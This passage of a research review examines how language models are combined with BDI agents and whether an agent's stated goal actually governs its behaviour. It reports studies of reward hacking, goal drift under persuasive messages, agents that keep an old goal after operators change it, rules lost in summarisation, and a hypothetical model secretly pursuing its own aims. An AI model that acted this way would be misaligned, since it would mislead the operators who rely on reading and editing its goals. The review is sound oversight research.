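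2. The language model returns one or more plans, each with a triggering event, conditions and a list of operations. It also lists any goals or beliefs it has invented and says what they mean.
3. An ordinary parser turns this text into plans and adds them to the library.
4. The interpreter pursues the goal as if the plans had always been there.

The model may create new goals and beliefs but not new actions, so a generated plan can affect the world only through actions that a programmer has already provided. If the agent reaches a new subgoal that has no plan, it queries the model again.

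The test agent is a robot on a grid that can see only the neighbouring squares. It has the goal `reach(home)` and no plans. Ciatto and colleagues give these as a good answer:

```
+!reach(Obj) : there_is(Obj, here).

+!reach(Obj) : there_is(Obj, Dir)
    <- move(Dir).

+!reach(Obj) : not there_is(Obj, _)
    <- ?random_free_dir(Dir); move(Dir); !reach(Obj).
```

If the robot is already at the object, it does nothing. If the object is on a neighbouring square, the robot moves there. Otherwise it takes a random step and tries again.

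The prompt describes `reach(home)` as getting to a situation in which home is at the robot's own position. This is effectively a success condition, but only the language model uses it. The interpreter still treats `reach(home)` as a procedural goal and drops it when a plan finishes.

Names matter more when a language model writes the plans. Renaming `go_home` to `g0034` throughout a program does not change how an interpreter runs it, but a language model relies on the name and its description to work out what the plan should do. Battistini (2025), in a master's thesis that shares its title with the conference paper, cites an older experiment in which GPT-4 solved 34 per cent of block-stacking problems with ordinary names and 4 per cent with arbitrary ones. The name and description no longer affect the plan once it is in the library, so if someone later corrects the description of `reach`,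 the agent will keep using the plan it already has.

Another gap is that the prototype calls the model automatically only if no plan in the library has a matching trigger. If plans match but none of their context conditions hold, it just logs which conditions failed. The parcel robot with a broken lift and a heavy parcel would therefore still be stuck, because its two delivery plans match but don't apply. A programmer could fix this with a last-resort plan that calls the generator explicitly, but would have to think of adding it.

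### How well the plans worked

Ciatto and colleagues ran each of four models five times. The robot got home in all five runs with GPT-4.1, three with Claude 3.7, two with DeepSeek V3 and one with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Five runs are too few to rank the models with much confidence. A model that succeeds in 80 per cent of runs would succeed in all five about a third of the time.

Battistini carried out a larger test with 360 runs on a five-by-five grid. Some prompts left out the English descriptions, some included them as hints, and some added remarks about the environment and how to use the actions.

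| Model | No descriptions | Hints | Hints and remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7% | 0% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 63% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 11% |

All eight runs that called the generator more than once failed, and the percentages exclude them. So the test provides no evidence that an agent can build a working hierarchy of plans through repeated requests, which was one of the design's attractions.

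All these models are now well behind the best ones, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The benefit of the descriptions is more likely to last, because no model can know what an engineer's private names refer to unless the names make it obvious or somebody explains them. Some of the old knowledge-engineering work therefore remains, as it does with a planner.

Counting every run that reaches home as a success is also generous, because it ignores how many steps the run took. The reference plans took an average of 33 steps. In successful runs, DeepSeek's plans took 38, Claude's 248, Gemini's 506 and GPT-4.1's 1,033, about thirty times the reference average. Battistini suggests that more general plans sometimes sacrifice efficiency.

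Both studies also tried to score the quality of the plans themselves. They counted features such as redundant plans, invented beliefs and the use of variables, and had a language model compare each answer with plans written by an expert. In the conference paper, GPT-4.1 came closest to the expert, with a score of 0.60 out of 1. In the thesis, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also the judge, scored highest despite having the lowest success rate, so scores like these are a poor substitute for running the plans.

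Running the plan can miss things too. One of DeepSeek's sample answers contains this plan, translated here into AgentSpeak notation:

```
+!reach(home) : there_is(home, here)
    <- stop.
```

The plan ends with `stop`, which seems sensible but, according to the prompt, stops the whole agent. That would do no harm in this test, because the robot has only one goal and is already home, but a parcel robot with the same plan would abandon its other deliveries.

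### Giving the model a smaller job

Two other designs give the language model a smaller role. In NatBDI, built by Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso in 2024, people still write the plans, but in structured English. The agent's beliefs are also English sentences. A model trained to judge entailment, meaning whether one statement follows from another, determines whether the beliefs satisfy a plan's condition. Suppose a plan applies when "the ice is on something hot" and the agent believes that the ice is in a pan on a lit stove. An ordinary interpreter would find no match, but an entailment model can accept that the belief satisfies the condition.

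If nobody has written a suitable plan, NatBDI falls back on a policy trained by reinforcement learning. *Instructing BDI Agents with Natural Language* (2026), a research project outline, describes NatBDI's evaluation on two tasks from ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science. The agent had to melt a substance in one task and find a non-living object in the other. Two tasks are a narrow basis for judging the approach. The outline proposes rebuilding NatBDI inside an established BDI platform, testing it on more tasks, and possibly letting the agent ask a person what to do when it has no plan.

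An engineer can read a NatBDI plan and confirm that it is sound, but can't confirm that the agent will use it only in the right situations. If the entailment model wrongly classifies a cold stove as hot, the agent runs a good plan in the wrong situation, and the error won't show in the plan's text. The fallback policy is even harder to inspect because it has no written plan.

Soar researchers had a language model supply goals and left the planning to the agent. In *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis* (2024), Kirk, Wray, Lindes and Laird describe a simulated robot that learns jobs such as tidying a kitchen. For each object, the robot asks what the goal should be, for instance that a mug should be in the dishwasher. It then handles the answers in stages:

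1. It collects several possible answers instead of accepting the first.
2. It checks whether it understands the words, can match them to objects it knows about, and could do what the answer requires.
3. If an answer fails, it tells the model what was wrong and asks for a repaired version.
4. It has the model choose among the answers that pass, and it can ask a person to confirm the choice.

The robot completed between 77 and 94 per cent of each task without a person's help, and completed every task when a person confirmed or rejected answers. The person mostly had to say yes or no, which is much less work than explaining where everything goes.

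The robot's checks test whether it can carry out an answer, not whether its owner would want it to. It could put a dirty mug in a cupboard as easily as in the dishwasher, so both answers pass. The checks remove many bad answers before anyone has to look at them, but a person still has to judge the rest.

### Plans, actions and impossible goals

A formal model of the task allows stricter checks. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) tested language models on 50 tasks described in English and checked every action against a hidden formal version of the task. The systems tested were not BDI agents, but the results are relevant to how a BDI agent should use a language model.

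The best combination of model and prompting method solved 78 per cent of the solvable tasks when the models had to return a complete plan, but the best result was only 40 per cent when they acted step by step. Acting step by step should be no harder, because an agent can read the whole description, make a complete plan and then carry it out. The agents changed the simulated world far more often than they inspected it, and most failed runs ended with an action whose precondition didn't hold. Adding a critic or a memory of earlier failures didn't improve on the basic design.

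Performance depended more on the model than on the prompting method. The models included the older Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so stronger models would probably do better. Still, the gap is some reason to have a model write whole plans and have an interpreter execute them, looking up the agent's beliefs each time it selects a plan.

An interpreter also ensures that the agent carries out the plan it has adopted. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) describes a common scaffold in which one step produces a plan and passes it to a general-purpose executor that is not forced to follow it. But once a generated plan is in a BDI library, the interpreter treats it like any other plan. A person can read the intention stack to see which steps come next, whether an engineer or a model wrote them.

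Ten of the 50 tasks were impossible, and the models identified them as impossible in fewer than 10 per cent of attempts. A BDI agent often gives up on a goal because it has run out of plans. If it can request a new plan whenever it has none, it may keep receiving plausible plans for a goal that it can't achieve. Unlike the agent at the bus stop, which gave up too soon, this agent could persist for too long, so its engineers would need to add a failure condition or a limit on requests.

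Other researchers are trying to generate plans without a language model. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) uses a logic for reasoning about what agents can achieve regardless of what others do. Such a method can give guarantees that a language model can't, but only about the formal model of the world that someone gives it.

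### A plausible plan with the wrong condition

Suppose the parcel robot has plans for delivering parcels but none for collecting them. Someone asks it to collect a parcel from room 204. The robot must never enter a room during a meeting, and the building's calendar supplies the belief `meeting_in(Room)` whenever one is in progress. The robot requests a plan and receives this:

```
+!collect(P, Room) : in(P, Room) & not occupied(Room)
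    <- go_to(Room); pick_up(P); go_to(mail_room); put_down(P).
```

With this plan, the robot will walk into meetings, because nothing in the robot ever adds a belief called `occupied` and so `not occupied(Room)` always holds. A reader might well approve the plan anyway, since the steps are in the right order, every action exists, and it seems to avoid rooms in use.

A simple program could catch this by checking that every belief in a condition has a source, such as a sensor, the calendar or another plan. The JaKtA prompt already asks the model to list the beliefs it invents, which makes the check easier. But the check wouldn't catch a condition that uses a real belief wrongly, such as `not meeting_in(mail_room)`. An engineer could find that mistake by running the plan in a simulator with a meeting under way in room 204.

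The obvious correction, `not meeting_in(Room)`, still leaves a fault, because a meeting may begin while the robot is on its way. A model checker could find this fault, and a separate rule in the robot's movement code could stop the robot from entering any room with a meeting in progress.

| Check | `not occupied(Room)` | `not meeting_in(mail_room)` | `not meeting_in(Room)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parse the plan and look up its actions | Misses the fault | Misses the fault | Misses the fault |
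| Look for the source of each belief | Finds it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Simulate with a meeting already under way | Finds it | Finds it | Misses it |
| Model-check the rule about meetings | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it |
| Block the door during meetings | Prevents the harm | Prevents the harm | Prevents the harm |

The last two checks work only if someone has written down the rule about meetings. The door rule also depends on the calendar being right. Model checking, which took hours for a single platoon vehicle, may be too slow for a plan that the robot needs immediately.

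Checking whether the plan's steps succeed wouldn't help. JaKtA's extension tracks the steps of a generated plan and removes the plan if one of them fails. If they all succeed, it treats the plan as executable, but Battistini points out that this isn't evidence that the plan achieves its goal. Here the robot would interrupt a meeting, collect the parcel and take it to the mail room, and every step would succeed.

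### Who vouches for a generated plan?

Generating all the answers in Battistini's experiment cost about one US dollar, not counting DeepSeek's, which were free. Reading them would take 60 hours if a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of the 360 runs. The reviewer would also have to work out which situations each context condition overlooks by looking only at the result, whereas an engineer who writes a condition has usually thought about when the plan should run.

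Generated plans at least give the reviewer something definite to correct. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contemporary Agent Technology* that telling a language model a new fact in a prompt doesn't reliably change what it produces in later sessions. But if an engineer corrects a plan in the library, the correction applies every time the agent uses that plan afterwards.

Much depends on when the model writes the plan. If engineers use the model during development, they can review, simulate and sometimes verify its plans before the agent starts work. The model saves them time, but they remain responsible for the plan library. The library becomes larger, but it still covers only situations that the engineers or the model identified in advance.

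A plan written while the agent is running can respond to something nobody foresaw, but the agent may use it before anyone has read it. In Battistini's test, the model took 1.5 seconds on average to answer, and six at most. Any proof that engineers had completed applied to the plan library as it was before the new plan was added. If something goes wrong, an investigator can read the plan and see that the model generated it, because JaKtA's extension records the request and settings that produced it. The record doesn't give a reason for each of the plan's conditions, whereas TacAir-Soar's rules were linked to the doctrine and interviews that explained them.

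The library may also change in ways its engineers don't expect. A new plan replaces any existing plan with the same trigger and context condition, and the prototype doesn't limit how many plans it stores. After a month without review, the library could contain dozens of plans that nobody has read, even though all of them are readable.

How much this matters depends on what the actions can do. If a generated plan can only move a robot around an empty grid, engineers can reasonably use it first and review it later. If it can open doors or spend money, they can restrict the actions available to unreviewed plans or require approval before the first use. Approval makes someone responsible for the plan again, but the agent then has to wait for a person in the unforeseen situations that required a new plan.

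## What stays readable when a language model handles dialogue or deliberation?

When a language model handles only the conversation, a BDI agent's beliefs and goals stay as readable as they were, though they may not match what a person said to the agent. When the model also takes part in deliberation, they are still easy to read but explain less of what the agent does. Three systems from 2025 and 2026 differ in how much the model does. In ChatBDI, it only translates. In a program for training child-helpline counsellors, it also answers messages that the BDI rules can't handle. In a design from the University of Utah, it does most of the deliberating.

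### ChatBDI: a translator for Jason agents

Agents written in Jason exchange messages in KQML, a formal language. Each message has a sender, a receiver, a speech act and content. The speech act determines what the receiving agent's interpreter does with the content: `tell` adds a belief, `achieve` adds a goal and `askOne` requests an answer. Few people would want to type such messages, so *ChatBDI* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025) proposes using a language model to translate between people and agents. *Let Me Talk to You!* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando) gives the full design.

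In their example, a user called Giacomo types a sentence to a software agent called `maria`. It mentions a bid of 255 euros for a flight from Paris to Athens on 15 December. The system handles the sentence as follows:

1. A go-between agent, itself a Jason program, asks `maria` for its beliefs and for the events and conditions in its plans. (Code)
2. A small neural network measures how close the sentence is in meaning to each of these, and the go-between picks the closest, such as the earlier bid `bid(flight, april, 11, london, madrid, 320)`. If nothing is close enough, Giacomo sees a message that the system didn't understand. (Model and code)
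3. The language model classifies the sentence as a `tell`. (Model)
4. The language model edits the earlier bid to fit the sentence, which gives `bid(flight, december, 15, paris, athens, 255)`. (Model)
5. The go-between sends this to `maria` under Giacomo's name, and the bid joins the agent's belief base. (Code)
6. If the new belief triggers a plan, the interpreter selects and runs it in the usual way. (Code)

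The language model chooses the speech act, which determines whether a sentence gives `maria` a belief or a goal, but it never chooses the agent's plans. In an earlier demonstration, a person asked an agent to build a house, and the agent responded by starting an auction among builders.

Translation into KQML is the weak point. Gatti and colleagues tested it on 229 sentences from ten domains, such as banking and cooking, using several small models that ran on a laptop. On average, the system found the right stored fact 82.9 per cent of the time and chose the right speech act 63.6 per cent of the time. It produced exactly the right content for 25.2 per cent of sentences, and got both the speech act and the content right for 17.5 per cent.

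These averages probably understate what the method could do. The best model chose the right speech act more than 90 per cent of the time, some content errors involved only capital letters or quotation marks, and much stronger models now exist. However, the speech-act test covered only statements and questions, so it provides no evidence about requests, which create the agent's goals.

One error printed by Gatti and colleagues involves a sentence containing the word "tell" that should have become a question. Such an error could put a false belief on record. In a constructed example, someone types "Tell me whether the lift is working" to the parcel robot, and the model translates this as a `tell` message with the content `lift_working`. The robot now believes that the lift is working. The closeness check in step 2 doesn't catch the error, because the sentence is about the lift. Jason also labels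 each belief with its source, so anyone who opens the belief base will find a clear but false entry attributed to a person who only asked a question. To discover the mistake, they would need to see the original sentence next to the message. Bădică and colleagues point out that reducing misinterpretation was one purpose of formal message languages.

The model can also distort what the agent reports. If a user asks how an agent handles some event, the agent returns the actual plan and the model describes it in English. In their comparison of designs, Gatti and colleagues list possible distortion of the agent's intent as a weakness of combining BDI agents with language models. A reader who knows AgentSpeak can still check the description against the plan.

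ChatBDI works with existing programs without changes to their agents' source code. In one demonstration, a person joined a ready-made auction, bid twice and won. The go-between adds plans to each agent while it is running, including plans for reporting its beliefs and for handling messages it can't process. The agent's plan library then differs from the one its engineers wrote, and Gatti and colleagues warn that this may be a security risk. According to Gatti's *Raise BDI Agents, First Steps* (2026), ChatBDI is now the language component of VEsNA, a framework that gives Jason agents bodies in three-dimensional virtual worlds.

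### A virtual child that can bypass its rules

Lilobot is a BDI program that plays a bullied child so trainee counsellors can practise before they talk to real children. Trainees should lead the conversation through five phases, from building rapport to wrapping up, and the child may leave if they don't. The original version struggled with complex sentences and had little variety in its replies. *Controlled Yet Natural* (Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman, 2025) added a language model to address both problems.

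Suppose a trainee types "How does that make you feel?" Ordinary code finds the most similar examples among more than 2,000 labelled ones, and the model uses them to classify the message as a question about feelings. The BDI rules then strengthen the child's belief that the trainee can be trusted, and the child's beliefs influence its desires. The program selects four sample replies, one of which says that the bullying makes the child sad, and the model writes a new reply in the same style.

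The rules are simple. For instance, an empathetic message adds 0.1 to the belief that the counsellor understands the child, as Denga (2025) explains in *Combining LLMs with BDI Systems for Training Children's Helpline Counsellors*, the thesis behind the system.

If the trainee's message doesn't fit any known type, the system bypasses the BDI rules. The language model receives the child's name, situation and current goal along with the trainee's latest message, and writes a reply. In an exchange from Denga's thesis, the trainee asks about the weather, and the child replies that it doesn't care about the weather and is trying to work out how to stop the bullying. The reply fits the child's goal, but the exchange doesn't change the child's beliefs, desires or intentions.

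The bypass matters little when the subject is the weather. In a constructed example with more at stake, a trainee suggests that the child write the teacher a note instead of talking to her. If no message type covers this suggestion, the bypass handles it, and the child might reply, "OK, I'll write one tonight." The transcript then contains a promise, but the agent has no intention of writing a note. When the trainee later asks about the teacher, the rules may select a reply in which the child refuses to tell anyone. The model is unlikely to detect the contradiction, because its prompt doesn't include the earlier conversation.

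Al Owayyed and colleagues first tested the model on prepared messages. It recognised all 14 message types in a set of 12 messages, while the original system recognised 12 and the median of four human coders was 13. The coders also rated replies on a seven-point scale without knowing their source. The model's replies averaged 6.30 and the human-written ones 6.28. The thesis's separate ratings for the bypass average 6.11, compared with 6.50 for replies based on samples, but this comparison is rough because the two groups answered different messages. Two of the eight bypass replies scored below 4 for coherence in a conversation about bullying.

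For the main experiment, 37 people recruited online played the counsellor for 15 minutes with each version, in random order. All of them had at least a bachelor's degree, which Dutch helpline volunteers also need. They rated each version on scales from −3 to +3:

| Measure | Rules only | With the language model | Probability that the model version is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like behaviour | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.975 |
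| Natural behaviour | −0.19 | 0.14 | 0.905 |
| Engagement | 1.84 | 2.01 | 0.845 |
| Attitude towards the child | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.988 |
| Overall experience | −0.02 | 0.46 | 0.991 |

When asked to choose, 26 of the 37 participants preferred the version with the language model. This is fairly good evidence that the model made the child more convincing. The experiment didn't measure whether people learned more about counselling. It also compared whole systems, so the effect of the bypass alone is unknown.

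Denga also tried letting a model update the child's beliefs. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Mistral all did this badly, either breaking the update rules or inventing new belief values. A current model might well follow the rules, but there is little reason to use one, because ordinary code can already do updates like adding 0.1 to a number reliably.

### The Utah design: a model at most steps of the loop

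Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026), in *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, describe an agent in which a language model writes nearly all the contents of the beliefs, desires, intentions and plan library. The example they use throughout is the question of how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to run the distance to the Moon at its closest approach if he could keep up his record pace.

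| Phase | What happens | Done by |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive | The agent turns the question into beliefs and a desire, "calculate the time required to run the Earth-Moon distance at Kipchoge's pace". | Model |
| Formalise | The desire becomes an intention with a success condition: a belief called `final_answer` exists. | Model |
| Deliberate | The agent looks for a matching plan. If there is none, it writes one: find the pace, find the distance, divide, round, answer. | Model |
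| Execute | The agent works through the steps, searching the web or calculating, and adds the results to its beliefs. | Model, in an order set by code |
| Verify | The agent checks the result of each step. | Mostly code |
| Satisfy | The agent checks the success condition, and returns to deliberation if it doesn't hold. | Mostly code |
| Review | After every three intentions, the agent keeps, rewrites or deletes plans in its library. | Model |

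Lawton and colleagues have built this loop, a plan library that persists between runs, and a program for testing the agent. They have yet to add a store that records where beliefs came from, a consistency check before the agent commits to an intention, a learned filter for intentions, or points where a person must give approval.

In the worked example, the goal changes when the model paraphrases it. The question requires an answer in thousands of hours and specifies the Moon's closest approach, but the desire omits both. The plan does include finding the Moon's minimum distance, and one belief includes rounding to the nearest 1,000 hours, but that is different from counting in thousands. An agent that followed the printed plan literally would answer 17,000 instead of the expected 17. Another problem is that two beliefs share the name `target_entity`, one for the distance and one for Kipchoge's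 speed.

The success condition leaves out even more of the question. It requires only that the agent have a belief called `final_answer`, whatever its value. In one run, the agent looked up the speed of light instead of Kipchoge's pace and answered 0.0003561723 hours, which would satisfy the condition. About 90 per cent of the conditions for individual steps have a similar form, so the speed of light can pass as the `denominator` that the plan needs. Code can run these checks quickly and reliably, but the model determines what they check.

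The agent's scores were low. Lawton and colleagues ran it with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 53 questions from the easiest level of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The agent answered five correctly both when it started without plans and when it started with 52 stored plans. It answered seven correctly when it had up to three attempts at each question and feedback on its wrong answers. People get about 95 per cent of such questions right, and early GPT-4 agents with tools got about 30 per cent. Lawton and colleagues mainly blame unreliable web searches and the agent's habit of searching the web when it should have opened a file. All three runs used the BDI loop, so they don't show whether the same model would have done better or worse without it.

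Lawton and colleagues argue that the stored plans improved the agent's reasoning even though the score didn't change. With a stored plan for the Kipchoge question, the agent looked up the right quantities and answered 16.95, which was marked wrong only because it wasn't rounded. This is a real improvement on using the speed of light, but it is only one question, and the stored plans came from earlier attempts at the same 53 questions.

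### The three systems on the three tests

None of the published experiments changed the recorded goal alone to test whether the agent's behaviour would change. This gap matters little for ChatBDI, because Jason's fixed interpreter uses the goal to select plans. The Utah agent's model reads the goal when it looks for a plan or writes one, but no rule makes it follow the goal, and models may not act on such text.

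The three tests also compare a goal record only with what the agent does. If the model in ChatBDI mistranslates a request, the resulting goal can be readable, operative and complete while the agent does something the person didn't ask for. A reader can catch this only by comparing the goal with the person's original words.

| System | Readable | Operative | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBDI | Yes. Beliefs, goals and plans stay in Jason's notation. | Yes. The interpreter uses them to select plans. | About as complete as in the original program, where plans could already hide preferences. |
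| Helpline agent | Yes. The child's beliefs have numerical values, and its current goal has a plain description. | Yes, when a message fits a known type. In a bypass, the goal is only a line in the prompt. | No. A bypass reply can contain a promise that matches no recorded intention. |
| Utah design | Yes, in English, but the text can leave out part of the request. | Not yet tested. | No. The model's unrecorded preferences can affect the plans, the searches and the success conditions. |

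## Does the goal written in a language-model agent's goal slot govern its behaviour?

The goal in a language-model agent's goal slot usually steers the agent. Current models follow most clear instructions, and changing an instruction normally changes what they do. But they also act on dispositions from training, the pattern of their own earlier actions, and remarks they come across while working, none of which appear in the slot.

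### The hopeful argument

Some philosophers have argued that putting language models inside agents makes advanced AI much safer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) set out the case in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. A language agent, in their sense, is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and stores its beliefs, desires and plans as English sentences. The argument runs roughly like this:

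1. The program gives the stored sentences their roles. The model forms plans from the agent's beliefs and desires, and the agent acts on those plans.
2. People can therefore state a goal directly, and the model's common sense supplies what the sentence means in a new situation.
3. People can also read the agent's goals and plans, and stop it if a plan is dangerous.
4. So language agents are much easier to direct and to monitor than AI systems that learn their goals from rewards.
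5. If advanced AI takes this form, people are much less likely to lose control of it.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hope that language agents can avoid the failures seen in two experiments with reward-trained programs. In one, researchers wanted a program to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the red brick over instead. In the other, a program learned to open chests in a world with many chests and few keys. When the researchers moved it to a world with few chests and many keys, it collected keys as if they were a goal in themselves. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that people can simply instruct a language agent to stack the bricks or open the chests, and that a model like GPT-4 encodes the fact that spare keys are useless.

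Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also estimate how much this would lower the risk of existential catastrophe. Carlsmith (2021) multiplied four probabilities, assuming that someone builds AI with general, human-like abilities: that safe systems are much harder to build than similar unsafe ones (0.4), that some systems then meet situations in which they seek power (0.65), that this power-seeking grows until humanity permanently loses control (0.4), and that the outcome is an existential catastrophe (0.95). The product is about 10 per cent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cut both figures of 0.4 to 0.04 and halve the 0.65, which gives about 0.05 per cent. With milder cuts they get 1.9 per cent. They chose the size of the cuts themselves, so the results show how much would follow if the argument were right, but are not evidence for it.

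Some replies do not dispute the central claim. Yum (2024) objects that making AI easier to direct also helps people who want to do harm with it. This objection depends on the goal slot working. Kirk-Giannini shares many of Yum's concerns but answers that the original claim was only about losing control. When Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted the argument on the AI Alignment Forum, a commenter asked whether the approach was too slow to be competitive, and why they had said so little about attacks on the underlying model.

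Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider whether a future language model might have goals of its own and write a plan for a Valentine's Day party that secretly served those goals. They doubt this for several reasons. The scaffold gives the model no information that its answers drive an agent, so the model has no incentive to mislead. Its weights don't change while the agent runs, so it could pursue a long-term scheme only by writing the scheme into the agent's memory, where people could read it. And an older model could check each plan for danger.

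The claim about what the model knows is weaker now, because many current scaffolds give the model tools and tell it to use them. The point about memory is still some reason to doubt that a model could carry out an elaborate scheme. But a model with a simple bias, such as favouring security over convenience, can act on it every time the scaffold calls it, without writing anything down.

### An interpreter that understands the words

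Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write that a language agent's architecture enforces the roles of its beliefs and desires. The architecture does enforce them in a BDI agent, whose interpreter has no aims of its own and runs the same plans even if a goal is renamed. But in a language agent, the code ensures only that the goal sentence reaches the model, and how that sentence affects behaviour depends on the model's weights.

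The model can respond to the meaning of the goal sentence, but it learned to do so in training, which also gave it other dispositions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention two examples. Models trained on human ratings tend to adjust their answers to what they expect the user to think. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to answer harmless questions helpfully, also explained how to steal without getting caught. Engineers who write goals in English don't have to design a reward for each new task, but someone still had to design the rewards used to train the model.

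The argument's explanation of why a language agent is easy to direct is also in tension with its claim that people can find out the agent's goal by reading the goal slot. The agent avoids flipping the Lego brick because its model has common sense about what people want, and that common sense isn't written in the slot. The explanation therefore relies on influences outside the slot, although the claim about reading the goal assumes that the slot is complete.

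A goal slot can reasonably be incomplete. A parcel robot run by a language model should not knock people over on its way to room 204, and nobody wants to list every such limit in its prompt. But someone reading the slot can't tell which unwritten limits and preferences the model has, or how strong they are.

### Four edits that test a goal

Suppose this robot's goal slot contains the sentence "Take parcel 12 to room 204." An experimenter can make four kinds of edit and compare the robot's behaviour before and after.

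| Edit | Expected if the sentence governs the behaviour | Sign of another influence |
|---|---|---|
| Change 204 to 310 | The robot goes to 310. | It still goes to 204. |
| Reword the sentence but keep its meaning | Nothing changes. | The robot behaves differently. |
| Delete the sentence | The robot stops or asks what to do. | It delivers the parcel anyway. |
| Keep the sentence and put up a poster praising the staff in room 310 | Nothing changes. | The robot goes to 310. |

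Language models can give different outputs for the same input, so each version needs many runs. If the robot reaches room 204 in 19 of 20 runs with the original sentence and in 1 of 20 with the changed one, the edit has an effect of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. An effect near 1 means the sentence controls this choice almost completely, and an effect near 0 means it has little or no influence.

Each test can mislead. After the deletion, the robot might still read "room 204" on the parcel's label or in its own log, so the experimenter has to remove the goal from those places too. The poster test works only because the poster is irrelevant to the goal; a notice that room 204 is flooded should change what the robot does. More generally, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that there is still no standard measure of whether an agent has kept its goal,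 and that it is still hard to distinguish reasonable adaptation from pursuit of a misunderstood goal.

### Goal drift in a trading simulation

An agent shows goal drift when it gradually moves away from the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* by having each agent manage a simulated investment fund. The agent's system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a model's input, gave it the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The agent then received news articles and emails containing arguments for the opposite goal, but no orders to switch.

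The drift score measures how much smaller a share of its budget the agent invested in line with its goal under pressure than in an undisturbed run. If the share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the score is 0.2. Arike and colleagues ran every setting with 20 random seeds.

When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Drift fell significantly in every case when the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should completely ignore the other consideration. The longer prompt changes the instruction as well as the wording, because the shorter one left open whether the agent could weigh anything else. A fund manager told only to maximise profits might reasonably pay some attention to angry stakeholders. While designing the experiment, Arike and colleagues also noticed that messages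 worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train into models.

In a harder version, the agent was told to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 such runs, though it was sometimes slow to sell old ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary goal. Replacing those steps with meaningless filler of the same length mostly removed the drift, so distance from the prompt was probably not the main cause. Replacing only the agents' own replies with nonsense made the agents increasingly likely to keep producing nonsense. Arike and colleagues tentatively conclude that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour.

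At the end of the runs that combined temporary goals with pressure, the researchers asked each agent what its goal was. GPT-4o mini usually named something close to the competing goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did, and the answers matched the drift scores well. The system prompt had stayed the same throughout, so in this experiment asking the agent was more informative than reading its goal slot.

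Newer models drift much less. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test with a more explicit prompt and found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model except GPT-4o mini. They then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the stated goal. Some other models wrote down the right goal but did not pursue it effectively. Most models recovered well from a similar handover in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, so the effect depends a lot on the task.

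Menon and colleagues also changed the goal partway through a run. They let a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to make emissions the goal and ran ten more steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it could reason before acting, but the standard version without that reasoning consistently kept to the old goal, as did Qwen3-235B. The test is demanding because the log still contained 15 steps of profit-seeking and nothing explained the change. But an operator who edits a running agent's goal would create the same situation. If the agent didn't switch, the operator would see the new goal in the slot while the agent pursued the old one.

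Models don't always follow the system prompt when a user message directly contradicts it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user.

Developers have since released much stronger models than any of these, so the scores probably overstate how much the best current agents drift. Long tasks can also go wrong without a change of goal. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a test in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business. The capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes had a "meltdown" and rarely recovered from it.

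### Deleting a rule

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides some of the clearest evidence that instructions work but depend on staying in the prompt. When an agent's log grows too long, many scaffolds have a model replace the older part with a summary. Chen tested what happens to a rule in that older part, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Seven models each did nine tasks three times, and every task ended with a request that would break the rule.

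No model broke the rule in any of the 189 sessions where it was in view. The models took the forbidden action 47 per cent of the time when they had no rule, and 30 per cent of the time after summarising. In another test, one model broke the rule in 60 per cent of sessions when Chen removed it from the summary by hand, and in none when Chen put it back. The rule therefore affected the models' behaviour when it was present, and the failures occurred because summarising had removed it.

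The type of rule mattered too. After summarising, violations rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as sending emails only in English, but by only 6 points for general safety rules. Violations did not rise for the rules against disclosing a customer's social security number or switching off audit logs, presumably because training had already taught the models to refuse such requests. A reader who saw the social security rule in the prompt might credit it with a refusal that would have happened anyway.

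Rules in the system prompt survived because the scaffold didn't summarise that part. A goal slot in the system prompt should survive too, but a goal that a user mentions halfway through a conversation could be lost.

### When training disagrees with the instruction

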